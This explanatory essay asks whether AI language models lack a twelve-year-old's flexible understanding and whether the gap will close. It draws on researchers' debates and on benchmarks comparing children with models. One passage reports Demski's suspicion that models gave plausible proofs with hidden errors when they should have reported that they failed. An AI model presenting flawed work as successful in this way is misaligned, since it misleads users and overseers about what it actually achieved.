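# Do AI systems lack a twelve-year-old's flexible understanding, and will the gap close?

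## What the claim says and where it comes from

The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer questions about law, chemistry, cookery and nearly anything else that people have written down, and they hold more facts than any person could. But some researchers think these systems understand less deeply than a child does. They argue that a child can use a little experience to act sensibly in an unfamiliar situation, while an AI system depends on many similar examples. The child's ability, which we call flexible understanding, includes working out a new rule from little experience, applying an idea to an unfamiliar case, and noticing when a familiar problem has changed. Other researchers think the gap is closing fast or has already closed. Much of the argument goes back to how companies build these systems.

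### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network that a company trains to predict text and then trains further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network is a program, loosely inspired by the brain, that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an answer. The answer depends on adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them.

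Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains how a language model is trained in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review. The model receives a stretch of text with the next word missing, such as "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Deserved" and "expected" should score high, while "grapes" and "apocalypse" should score close to zero. A separate program then compares these probabilities with the actual next word, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual word would score higher next time.

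The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the real next word. If it gave "deserved" a probability of one half, the error is about 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the error is about 4.6, and a network that was certain and right has an error of zero. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, consists of repeating this step across an enormous body of web pages, books and transcripts. (The unit is really a token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one.)

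A toy example in Bhatia (2026), *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, suggests why guessing words can teach a model more than style. The example uses the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote out solved games as sentences in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols of a sentence record the starting board, each later symbol records which tile moves, and a full stop marks the end. To continue such a sentence correctly, a network has to produce a legal and useful move, so predicting the next symbol amounts to solving the puzzle.

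Ordinary text includes worked sums, and doing the sum helps a network predict the last line. But a network that has been trained on the same sum hundreds of times can recall the answer instead, and both methods reduce its prediction error equally. The two sides disagree about how often models work out the answer and how often they recall it.

AI models have broad knowledge because they train on so much text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million words between birth and adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. On those figures, a model takes in at least fifty thousand times as much language as a person does by adulthood. According to *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026), models can also combine relevant pieces of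 knowledge and generalise from known examples, though the paper notes that critics still accuse them of relying mainly on memory.

Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers turn it into an assistant. They train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then use people's rankings of rival answers to push it towards the kind that people prefer. Conversations with users don't normally change a finished model's weights.

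### What o1 added

By 2022 researchers had noticed that language models did better on arithmetic and logic when told to think step by step, because writing out the working improved the answer. OpenAI trained a model, o1, to do this, and released an early version on 12 September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described it as an extension of the step-by-step prompt. o1 was the first well-known reasoning model. Reasoning models, also called "large reasoning models", are large language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

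The training method is reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a program for good results and letting it find its own way to them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described it in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model receives a problem and produces perhaps thousands of steps of working, then a solution. A grader marks the solution, and that mark is used as the training signal for every step in the attempt, making those steps more likely if the attempt succeeded and less likely if it failed.

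The method does not require people to write out worked solutions by hand, which would be very expensive. It does need answers that a computer can mark right or wrong, so it suits mathematics and code far better than tasks like consoling a friend. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) points out that OpenAI has not published the exact recipe, and Sutskever said only that o1 was "ostensibly" made this way.

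OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that o1 learned in training to break hard steps into easier ones, catch its own mistakes, and try another approach when the current one fails. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent working on the problems. o1 also beat experts with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI, on a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI added that this meant o1 was better at some problems such an expert should be able to solve, not that it was more capable in all respects.

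The early version of o1 looked much less impressive on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize, which runs a test made of such puzzles, found that it scored 18% on a mostly private set. GPT-4o scored 5%, so the new training had helped. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked that training, scored 14% in less than a tenth of the time.

### The claim in its holders' words

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. It appears in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it "a reasonable guess" that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was still less general at reasoning than a human child. They say GPT-5 could recite from more textbooks but had plausibly memorised "a vastly greater volume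 of shallower patterns than a human child would use", whereas the child relies on "deeper mental gears". They grant that the child's gears give better results in some cases and worse results in others.

Multiplication illustrates the claim. Suppose one pupil has memorised the answers to ten thousand multiplication problems and another has learned how to carry. On a test drawn from those ten thousand, they get the same score, and the first pupil may well finish sooner. But only the second can work out 4,182 times 617, which is not on the list. Shallowness, in this sense, means relying on many memorised patterns where a person would use a few deeper ideas. A shallow system can still get very high marks, and its shallowness gets harder to detect as the list grows, because a long enough list covers almost anything an examiner thinks of asking.

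In *The Shallowness of Current AIs* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares point to four demonstrations: a Pokémon video game, the board game Go, reading clocks and calendars, and a riddle about a doctor. They also acknowledge that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and write that "it's not clear how long this shallowness will last". They suggest that a little more scale might end it, much as a human brain is broadly a chimpanzee's brain made three or four times larger, or that it might take one new algorithm, or four. "Nobody knows", they say. They don't present the shallowness as reassuring, because their warning is about the systems that come after the shallow ones.

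Sutskever, who helped to build the technology, puts it more bluntly. He told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the amount of data a model is trained on and knows much less, but "whatever they do know, they know much more deeply somehow". He called it fundamental that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means doing well on cases unlike those met in training, and the complaint that models do it badly is far older than ChatGPT. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Gary Marcus traces his own version to 1998, when he argued that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training data but tend to fail on cases outside it. In June 2026 Patel restated the worry for that year's models, arguing that most of their improvement had come from more and better data and that it was not clear they had become much quicker learners.

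Mitchell shares much of this diagnosis. In people, she writes, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but in AI it does not. A system can outperform people at advanced mathematics and then fail a primary school problem. This uneven profile is commonly called jaggedness. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast interview from August 2026, she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. If she is right, it is slightly odd to ask what age a model has reached, because no child of any age has such a jagged profile. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, since they also call human strengths and weaknesses a poor guide to what an AI will find hard. The comparison with a child is still useful as a minimum standard, because we can test whether a machine trained on a vast number of textbooks can also do what people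 do without special training.

The age varies with the writer. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with a six-year-old, and Marcus chose "a bright (and patient) seven-year-old". Yudkowsky and Soares refer to a child in general and, for clocks and calendars, to American fourth-graders, who are nine or ten. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old is the oldest. These ages are mostly figures of speech, not measurements, and none of these writers uses twelve. Twelve is a convenient marker because a twelve-year-old reads fluently, can do arithmetic and can follow the rules of a complicated game, but has no professional training. If a model falls short of a twelve-year-old, a lack of professional training cannot be the reason.

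### Three things to test

High exam marks cannot settle the matter because, as the multiplication example suggests, a system may have memorised the answers. Mitchell points out that tests written for people are designed for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet. Her example is GPT-4, which did very well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that the earlier questions were in its training data. Nobody can yet open a model and count its "mental gears" either, but researchers can look for behaviour that gears would produce and memorised answers would not. The claim then divides into three smaller ones.

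One concerns working out a new rule from a few examples. A twelve-year-old visiting cousins finds them in the middle of a card game nobody has explained. After watching three rounds, the child concludes that a red card reverses the order of play and that a pair earns another turn. Many other rules would fit those three rounds, but the child settles on sensible ones and drops them if the fourth round proves them wrong. A fair test of a model needs a rule that was not in its training data, which is difficult to guarantee when that data includes most of what people have published.

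Another is staying correct when a familiar problem changes. If a twelve-year-old who plays draughts is told that today the first player to lose every piece wins, the child starts giving pieces away, even though the board and moves are the same and nearly every habit from past games is now a mistake. A system that relied on memorised patterns would be liable to keep playing by the old rules. It matters just as much that the answer stays the same when only the wording of a question changes, so a system needs some sense of which differences count. Mitchell reports that AI systems can answer a question perfectly in one form and struggle with another that means the same to any person.

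The remaining part is learning from hours or days of experience. A twelve-year-old at a new school gets lost between lessons on Monday, but by Friday knows the way, which teacher minds about lateness, and where the shorter lunch queue is. Nobody marked any of this right or wrong. Sutskever makes the same observation about a teenager learning to drive, who has a sense from the first minute of how badly it is going, without an outside grader.

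People learn continuously from experience (University of Sydney, 2026), but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. The model can still use the information available to it during a task, and the software around it (the harness) can save notes for it to read later. It is an open question whether good notes can replace continual learning, which is lasting learning that happens after training. A person who kept a perfect diary but couldn't form new memories would do some jobs well and others terribly.

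A system could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, it might infer the rule of a card game in seconds but not remember it the next day. Someone who says that AI has or has not caught up with a child may have only one of the three tests in mind, and we can't conclude much about the week at school from evidence about card-game rules.

AI models have changed a great deal since o1, which scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in early 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that by late 2026 AI had helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By then, the makers of SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, had struck out their statement that ordinary people outscore every model. (Their human score, 83.7%, came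 from only nine people.) Kelly's team, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for failures on easy questions. They gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family. The team built each family from a question that at least one recent model had already got wrong, so the test was not a fair sample of easy questions. Across the whole test, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

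## Arguments that something is missing, and the replies

Researchers tend to explain a model's failure on an easy question in one of two ways. Some think today's methods lack an idea that every child's brain already uses, so models will keep failing in new places however many old failures companies fix. Others think the models haven't yet had enough of the right training. The fullest argument between these camps is *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Its stated subject is how soon AI will surpass people, but much of it concerns what the models lack.

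Demski grants that the models of 2025 did badly on new kinds of problems, needed far more data than a person does, and couldn't do many things that a person with the same knowledge could do. But he doubts that these faults are fundamental.

### How many ideas does a mind need?

Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind, like a steel bridge, doesn't come together by accident. He thinks it probably needs several "algorithmic ideas", meaning general principles about how a system should learn. Evolution found them through an immense search, in which each small change to the brain was tested over an animal's whole life. Researchers have found only a few, and he isn't much impressed by them. He thinks we should be very unsure how many are left to find unless we have good evidence that the list is nearly complete.

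Demski agrees that intelligence needs ideas but expects the remaining ones to be easier to find. He argues that the same reasoning would make bridges seem far off even when engineers were already working on them. His main evidence is that AI companies have changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits. Pretraining alone could at best bring a model up to the level of the people who wrote its text. ChatGPT, in November 2022, added training on people's preferences, which raised the limit to whatever people can recognise as good, since most people can recognise a better joke than they can write. In September 2024, o1's training raised the limit again, to whatever a computer can check.

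Benson-Tilsen answers with the analogy of someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concludes that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented things other than horses. Demski prefers the analogy of water rising behind a dam, where it would be odd to take comfort from the dam not having overflowed yet. Benson-Tilsen replies that the water rose because a dam upstream opened, and that the upstream dam can't open any further. The water upstream stands for the stock of human writing, which he says models have already absorbed. Demski thinks that water is still arriving, and that a model able merely to find and combine every published idea about AI could burst the next dam.

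Another possibility is that current models are too small. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, and Demski compares current ones to a parrot trained on the whole internet, whose small brain may explain why it recites well but generalises badly. Experiments in training models on small amounts of text had also persuaded him that the need for so much data isn't fundamental. If he is right, the weakness on new problems should shrink fairly smoothly as models grow. But he doesn't expect size alone to be enough soon, and he ended the debate less confident than he began it.

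Mateusz, an attendee at an earlier live debate, compared all this to whack-a-mole, because critics name a weakness, engineers fix it, and critics then find another. Demski is happy to fix weaknesses one at a time. He says a safety researcher might lose everything at the first missed problem, but an engineer who fails to make a model cleverer can try again. That is true, but Mateusz replied that retrying may not help if all the weaknesses have a common source. Fixing individual weaknesses produces a general ability only if the fixes also cover cases nobody has thought of.

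If engineers are removing the source of the failures, new ones should become rarer and harder to find, but if they are only fixing failures one at a time, new ones should keep appearing at about the same rate. Results from the elementary questions that Kelly's team set in 2026 partly support both views, since the best models rarely failed on a single try but did worse when they had to be right every time.

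### Concepts before words

The part of Benson-Tilsen's case most relevant to children is about where concepts come from. A toddler gets the idea of a thing to sit on by climbing on chairs, falling off them and dragging them around, and then learns the word "chair" for it. Benson-Tilsen says that children do most of their learning this way. He calls it "originary", meaning that the idea starts in the learner, even if a billion people have had it before. A language model, by contrast, gets the concept from sentences written by people who already had it.

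In his view, a model can combine its concepts in new ways but can't rework them to fit new circumstances. In an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he therefore predicted that any trained model would have a limit beyond which it couldn't recognise new analogies, and that people would be able to go well beyond that limit. He expected this to hold even if the model kept training in the usual way after release. Someone who blames a lack of training would expect the limit to keep moving outwards until it passed the human one.

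Demski agrees that models mostly copy their concepts but thinks they also invent a little. He cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of a hidden function. If the examples showed that f turns 2 into 7 and 5 into 16, for instance, the model could sometimes write out the rule (multiply by three and add one), although no example had contained it. Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, because he thinks the model already had the necessary elements and learned only that "f" was the name for a combination of them, much as a toddler learns the word "chair" after the harder work of forming the concept.

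He seems to be right about that experiment, since a model trained on a lot of code has certainly been exposed to multiplication and addition. But Demski also has a fair complaint. If we dismiss every new thing a model does because it combines old things, "creativity" may come to mean whatever models can't yet do. Much of human invention wouldn't count as creative by that standard either.

Benson-Tilsen next argues that text records the results of thinking and leaves out most of the thinking. Mathematicians publish a proof but not the many approaches they gave up on. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how discovery works, but many of the small rejections and half-formed combinations pass too quickly for the thinker to notice. A model that learns to predict finished work is therefore trained on the results without most of the steps that led to them.

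Training like o1's considerably weakens this argument, because the model produces its own working and can learn steps that nobody ever wrote down. Demski expects that a model trained on harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions. He adds in the comments that the model probably has to succeed at least once before there is anything to reward. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing a success. With a one-in-a-billion chance, even a million attempts have only about a 0.1% chance. So this training can strengthen a habit of thought that the model already shows occasionally, but it will struggle to create a new one unless engineers can find a series of easier problems that lead up to it.

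Demski also argues that models might go far beyond us without forming concepts as a child does. He uses the phrase "deductive closure", which came up at the live debate, for everything that follows from combining what people already know. For example, if one paper shows that an enzyme needs zinc and another shows that a compound strips zinc from cells, it follows that the compound stops the enzyme, even if nobody has read both papers. The larger "inductive closure" adds the general rules that the known facts suggest, then whatever follows from those rules, then the further rules that these new facts suggest, and so on.

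These ceilings are very high, but calling them ceilings hides the difficulty of finding the worthwhile results below them. The deductive closure of mathematics contains every theorem that anyone could ever prove from today's axioms, including infinitely many that are of no interest. The dispute is about whether models can find the good ones.

Demski admitted that the models of 2025 were far below the ceiling. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got a plausible one with a basic error hidden in it, often assuming what it was supposed to prove. He suspected that training pushed models to give people what they asked for when they should have reported that they had failed. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems have since earned a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. A year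 earlier, no model had solved the hardest problem. Demski's guess that better training would fix the faulty proofs looks like a good one, at least for competition problems.

### The missing update

If a stranger talks fluently about sailing, we assume that they could cope with an unfamiliar boat. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for language models. In his view, people who saw a machine write a good essay concluded that machines had become more intelligent than expected, but they should also have concluded that writing an essay takes less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the "missing update".

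Chess is a useful precedent. Many people once supposed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world champion. After IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, people stopped thinking that chess required general intelligence.

A good essay is weaker evidence of understanding if machines without understanding can often write one. Suppose we believe that a machine with real understanding would write a good essay 90% of the time, and a machine without it only 1% of the time. A good essay then multiplies the odds of understanding by 90. If we then learn that a machine without understanding writes a good essay 60% of the time, the same essay multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

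That is still a small push towards understanding, so the missing update can't prove that models lack it. If essays, law exams and computer programs need less general intelligence than we thought, the same may be true of most paid work. Machines could then take over much of it without ever acquiring a child's flexibility, which is awkward for anyone who finds the argument reassuring.

Demski says he was surprised, because in 2016 he would have expected such fluent conversation to come with much more "actual understanding". He takes seriously the possibility that language models are like the first aeroplanes, and that the rest of what he expected will arrive as the technology matures. He also concludes from the surprise that AI advances more through small steps and larger scale than through rare deep insights. Benson-Tilsen had not changed his mind by 2026. He thinks the surprising discovery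 was how much skill a simple method could extract from human text, and that we learned little from it about how to build minds like the ones that wrote the text.

Benson-Tilsen expects models to be strongest at tasks that are short, easy to mark and well supplied with examples. They are, but Demski expects this too. Evolution can favour a genetic change whose benefit comes twenty years later, while AI training mostly rewards quick tasks, and both men think this difference should make models' skills uneven. We therefore can't use the unevenness alone to decide which of them is right.

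### Knowing a lot and working things out

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the skill and knowledge built up from past learning, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problems. In people the two tend to go together, partly because learning takes time, so someone who learns quickly will know more by thirty than someone who learns slowly. An exam on facts therefore also partly measures how quickly a person learns. A model is trained on so much more text than a person reads that it can have an expert's knowledge without being as quick to learn.

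Demski describes language models as having mostly crystallised intelligence and a little fluid intelligence. He thought Benson-Tilsen was saying they had no fluid intelligence, but Benson-Tilsen grants them "a tiny but nonzero amount", and somewhat more if we count the whole process that trains them. So the two disagree mainly about whether the small amount will grow. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a similar distinction in a remark that Willison republished in January 2025. Chollet wrote that passing the first version of ARC-AGI shows that a system has some fluid intelligence, but shows "rather little" about how close it is to a person's.

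The border between crystallised and fluid ability can also move. *Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence* illustrates this with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Its neural networks hold crystallised skill, which they use to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning. Its search through possible continuations is the fluid part. The search produces strong games, the networks train on those games, and the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaZero, a later program, ran the same loop starting from only the rules.

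If a company can turn each new kind of problem into training material quickly enough, weak fluid intelligence may not hold its models back for long. Children do something similar when they work out seven times eight by adding and later just remember it. But weak fluid intelligence will still hold models back when a problem is new and must be solved in an afternoon, as when a child learns an unfamiliar card game.

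Changing a game's rules, such as playing draughts so that the usual loser wins, could help distinguish a model that relies on stored skill from one with strong fluid intelligence. The first should recover only after training on the altered version, while the second should adapt without new training. But if a company had trained its model on the altered version without disclosing it, outsiders couldn't tell which kind of model it was.

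### Having thoughts and checking them

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), Rafael Harth divides intelligence differently. One part of the mind generates thoughts, which simply pop up, and another assesses them, as when somebody mulls over a clever idea and gradually sees that it won't work. Harth argues that language models have a superb generator but no specialised assessor, like a brilliant, well-read person who always says the first thing that comes to mind.

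An assessor matters most when each step of an argument depends on the last. Harth's test case is a puzzle about seven cards in a circle, each with a number on it. Exactly four cards, all consecutive, must have neighbours that match each other. Most people try all zeros, which fails because every card has matching neighbours. Next they might try alternating 0 and 1, which nearly works, and changing the last card to 2 gives 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. The second to fifth cards now have matching neighbours and the other three don't.

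In April 2023, GPT-4 immediately guessed an answer to this puzzle and got it wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out some reasoning and was occasionally right. By early 2025, o3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek checked their conclusions and started again if they found a mistake. Harth saw this as a way to imitate an assessor using only a generator. He guessed that it could handle about four dependent steps, but admitted the number was arbitrary.

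That number is far too low for late 2026. METR, which evaluates AI, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that this length doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, a more than tenfold rise in a year. Harth had allowed that sequential reasoning might be "a single trick" that models could extend very quickly, and for software this now looks closer to the truth than his slow scale.

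Harth has a better defence in a distinction he drew within sequential reasoning. On his account, models should do best where they can easily check each result, worse where they can't, and worst where progress depends on inventing a new concept. The Redwood post also treats easily checked tasks that need few new ideas as a separate category. But the opposing camp would expect the same pattern, because companies train models most heavily on work that a computer can mark. Testing the two accounts against each other would require training a model just as heavily on work that is hard to check. If Harth is right, the model should still do worse on that work because it lacks an assessor.

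### The price of a new insight

The blogger Taylor Gordon Lunt makes a related argument about how much work discovery takes. There are at least 10^120 possible games of chess, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Ignoring obvious blunders leaves around 10^40, and good players cut that further with patterns that they or others discovered. Lunt calls discovering such patterns "deep thinking" and using them "shallow thinking". Shallow thinking can be slow, careful and logical, but it is shallow because someone else has already done the exploring.

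AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, shows how much more computing it takes to discover patterns than to apply them. It discovered its patterns by playing millions of games against itself in three days. Lunt estimates that this took ten billion to a hundred billion times as much computing as playing one game afterwards. A language model in use is like the finished program. Its weights no longer change, so it can apply what training found but, Lunt argues, can hardly explore for itself. It could in theory learn chess by playing itself on paper and keeping notes, but this would take "an absurd amount of time and money".

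Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, had already replied to an earlier version of the argument under *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*. He thinks written working probably solves the problem, because it lets a model make progress it couldn't make in one pass through its network. If it doesn't, he expects companies to invest heavily in models that feed their internal numbers back into themselves without first turning them into words, once they see that they need them. Several groups are already building such models. Lunt agreed that almost any design would work at sufficient scale, but thought that current models become about as clever as a shrimp when they leave familiar patterns. Kokotajlo has since grown more confident, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he brought forward his forecast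 for the automation of programming.

Lunt's argument doesn't easily account for children. A twelve-year-old doesn't need millions of games to play draughts sensibly, so either the child does very little deep thinking or deep thinking can require little search. Lunt says that humanity spreads its search across many minds and centuries. That explains why modern grandmasters know better openings than old ones did, but not how a child finds a decent plan in a game the family made up at lunch. Some quality of the learner that Lunt leaves out must be saving an enormous amount of search.

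Lunt proposes a good test. A computer invents a random two-player game with a huge number of positions and a short, structured set of rules, and the model has to say whether the first player can force a win within a given number of turns. Knowing chess or Go would not help. On Lunt's view, reasoning at length should hardly improve a model's performance, while Kokotajlo's view implies steady gains as models learn to reason at length effectively. Lunt didn't run the test because failure seemed too obvious to be worth checking. Anyone who runs it now will have to decide whether the model may write and run its own code, because a good programmer could build a small AlphaGo Zero for the game.

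### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever's complaint in his November 2025 interview with Patel was about learning in general. He asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, only more so.

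The usual reply is that evolution gave people a head start, so it is unfair to count only the hours of learning since birth. Sutskever accepts this for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But our ancestors didn't write software, and people still learn to do it quickly and reliably. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. This doesn't necessarily follow, since evolution may have given us general habits of planning and imitation that also help with programming. Even then, models would still lack those habits.

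The companies' spending seems to support him. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose remarks appear in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that test scores have risen with the help of billions of dollars paid to doctors, scientists and other experts, who write questions, answers and worked reasoning aimed at the abilities the tests measure. A medical student also needs teaching, but doesn't need a new textbook for every kind of patient. Still, a competing company may buy examples just because that is the fastest way to improve, so we can't infer from the spending how well its models would have generalised without them.

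If Sutskever is right, heavy training in one skill should help surprisingly little with related skills, and companies should have to keep buying examples for each new field they enter. If models only needed broader training, each new field should be cheaper to add than the last. Sutskever regards people as proof that much better generalisation is possible, and his company exists partly to find out how to achieve it.

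### Telling a missing idea from missing practice

It is hard to say what evidence would settle whether AI systems need a new idea or just more training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, combined reinforcement learning, which was decades old, with step-by-step working, which researchers already knew helped. Both camps can claim o1 as support, because the combination could count as a new idea or as more training. People who favor training can also explain any failure by saying the system needs more of it, while those who think an idea is missing can respond to any success by saying that the task didn't require the idea.

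Demski pressed Benson-Tilsen for concrete predictions. Benson-Tilsen dislikes the demand because practical tests nearly always consist of short, clearly marked and rather similar tasks, the kind that models can master without the ability he cares about. But he did name three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: produce many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones, do insightful science on their own, or match existing models after training on 300 times less data. (He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times.) AI's part in the 2026 progress on the Navier–Stokes problem casts doubt on the prediction about science. The prediction about concepts is harder to judge, since a model can prove a difficult theorem using concepts that people made.

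Some readers of the debate also said what would change their minds. Cole Wyeth, who thought that models were hopeless at acting in the world, agreed to reconsider if they could handle realistic software tasks that take a person eight to sixteen hours. Redwood Research has since described AI systems completing very large, easily checked tasks, so whether Wyeth's condition has been met depends on what counts as realistic. Another reader defended Claude's poor play at Pokémon on the grounds that nobody had trained it for anything similar, and said that evidence of such training would prove the defence wrong. It is good for a prediction to state in advance what practice the model has had, but outsiders can rarely check this because companies don't publish their training tasks.

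Benson-Tilsen said that he would be most impressed by a model that reached an interesting concept for itself, even one that people already have. His example is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that no list can contain every endless decimal. The argument constructs a new decimal by changing the first digit of the first number on the list, the second digit of the second, and so on, so that the result differs from every number on the list. To test whether a model can discover this argument, researchers would have to remove it from the training text, along with the large part of modern mathematics that builds on it. That would take a lot of work, but it would distinguish invention from memory better than any exam.

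An easier method is to count the examples needed to learn an unfamiliar skill. Suppose people need ten and a model needs ten thousand. The company then gives its next model ten times as much general training, none of it on that skill. If the new model needs only a thousand examples, general training is narrowing the gap, and more of it may close it completely. If the new model still needs ten thousand, while its scores on familiar tasks keep rising, the problem is probably the way it learns. The final score on the new skill wouldn't show the difference, because a slow learner can reach the same score with more examples.

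## Tests given to both children and AI models

These arguments have mostly relied on an imagined child. Psychologists have tested children for more than a century, and since about 2022 several groups have given the same questions to children and to AI models. The largest comparison, *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, June 2026), compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 from Colombia, Germany and Canada.

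### Six tasks for ages 5 to 12

The models all accept pictures as well as text, and all six tasks are multiple choice. In two of them, the child matches a word or a sentence to a picture. The maths task ranges from recognising numbers to fractions. In another task, the child answers questions about what the people in short stories believe or feel. In matrix reasoning, the child picks the missing corner of a three-by-three grid of patterns. In mental rotation, the child decides which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is its mirror image.

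The software gives harder questions to children who are doing well, so the raw percentage of right answers would mean little. Instead, it places children and questions on a single scale. If a child has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a right answer is e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)). A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a child one point above it has a 73% chance. The full version also allows for lucky guesses. Tan's team could use these scores to estimate how the children would have done on questions they never saw.

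The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and maths. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the maths questions that the team kept for its question-by-question analysis. But even the best models were weak at matrix reasoning, and all 22 did about as well as random guessing on mental rotation.

Models and children also found different questions hard. In maths, the children struggled with multiplication and fractions, while the models did worst on questions that involved counting things in a picture. On maths, sentences and stories, the smallest models' answers most resembled those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models' answers resembled those of abler children. Vocabulary and matrix reasoning didn't show this pattern, so we can't use these results to give a model a single mental age.

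The results probably understate what AI could do by the end of 2026. The three commercial models in the study were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones have replaced them. The team also limited those three to 2,048 tokens per answer, a low limit for a reasoning model on a hard pattern puzzle.

### Tangled lines and hidden blocks

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) contains 388 picture questions modelled on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The tasks include finding the odd one out among near-identical drawings, following a tangled line to its end, and counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden.

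Eighty children, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a 20-question version of the test in a 45-minute class period. Most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro consistently scored above that level, and it was still about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the children's averages ranged from about 40% to 90% and the models' from about 5% to 45%.

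These gaps are approximate, because 20 percentage points on a 20-question test is only four questions and all the children came from a single school population. But results on the full test show a similar pattern. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, compared with 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On questions about how many blocks were in a stack, the adults were always right and no model scored above 20.5%.

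One question shows three winding lines that join a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, switched lines at a crossing, and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. Chen's team thinks this error is typical, and that it happens because models turn a picture into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact course of a curve.

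By July 2026, scores on BabyVision were much higher. The Chinese company Moonshot tested several models on it when it launched its own model, Kimi K3. Kimi (2026) reports 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85.7% for Kimi K3 and 81.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Half a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 14.2%.

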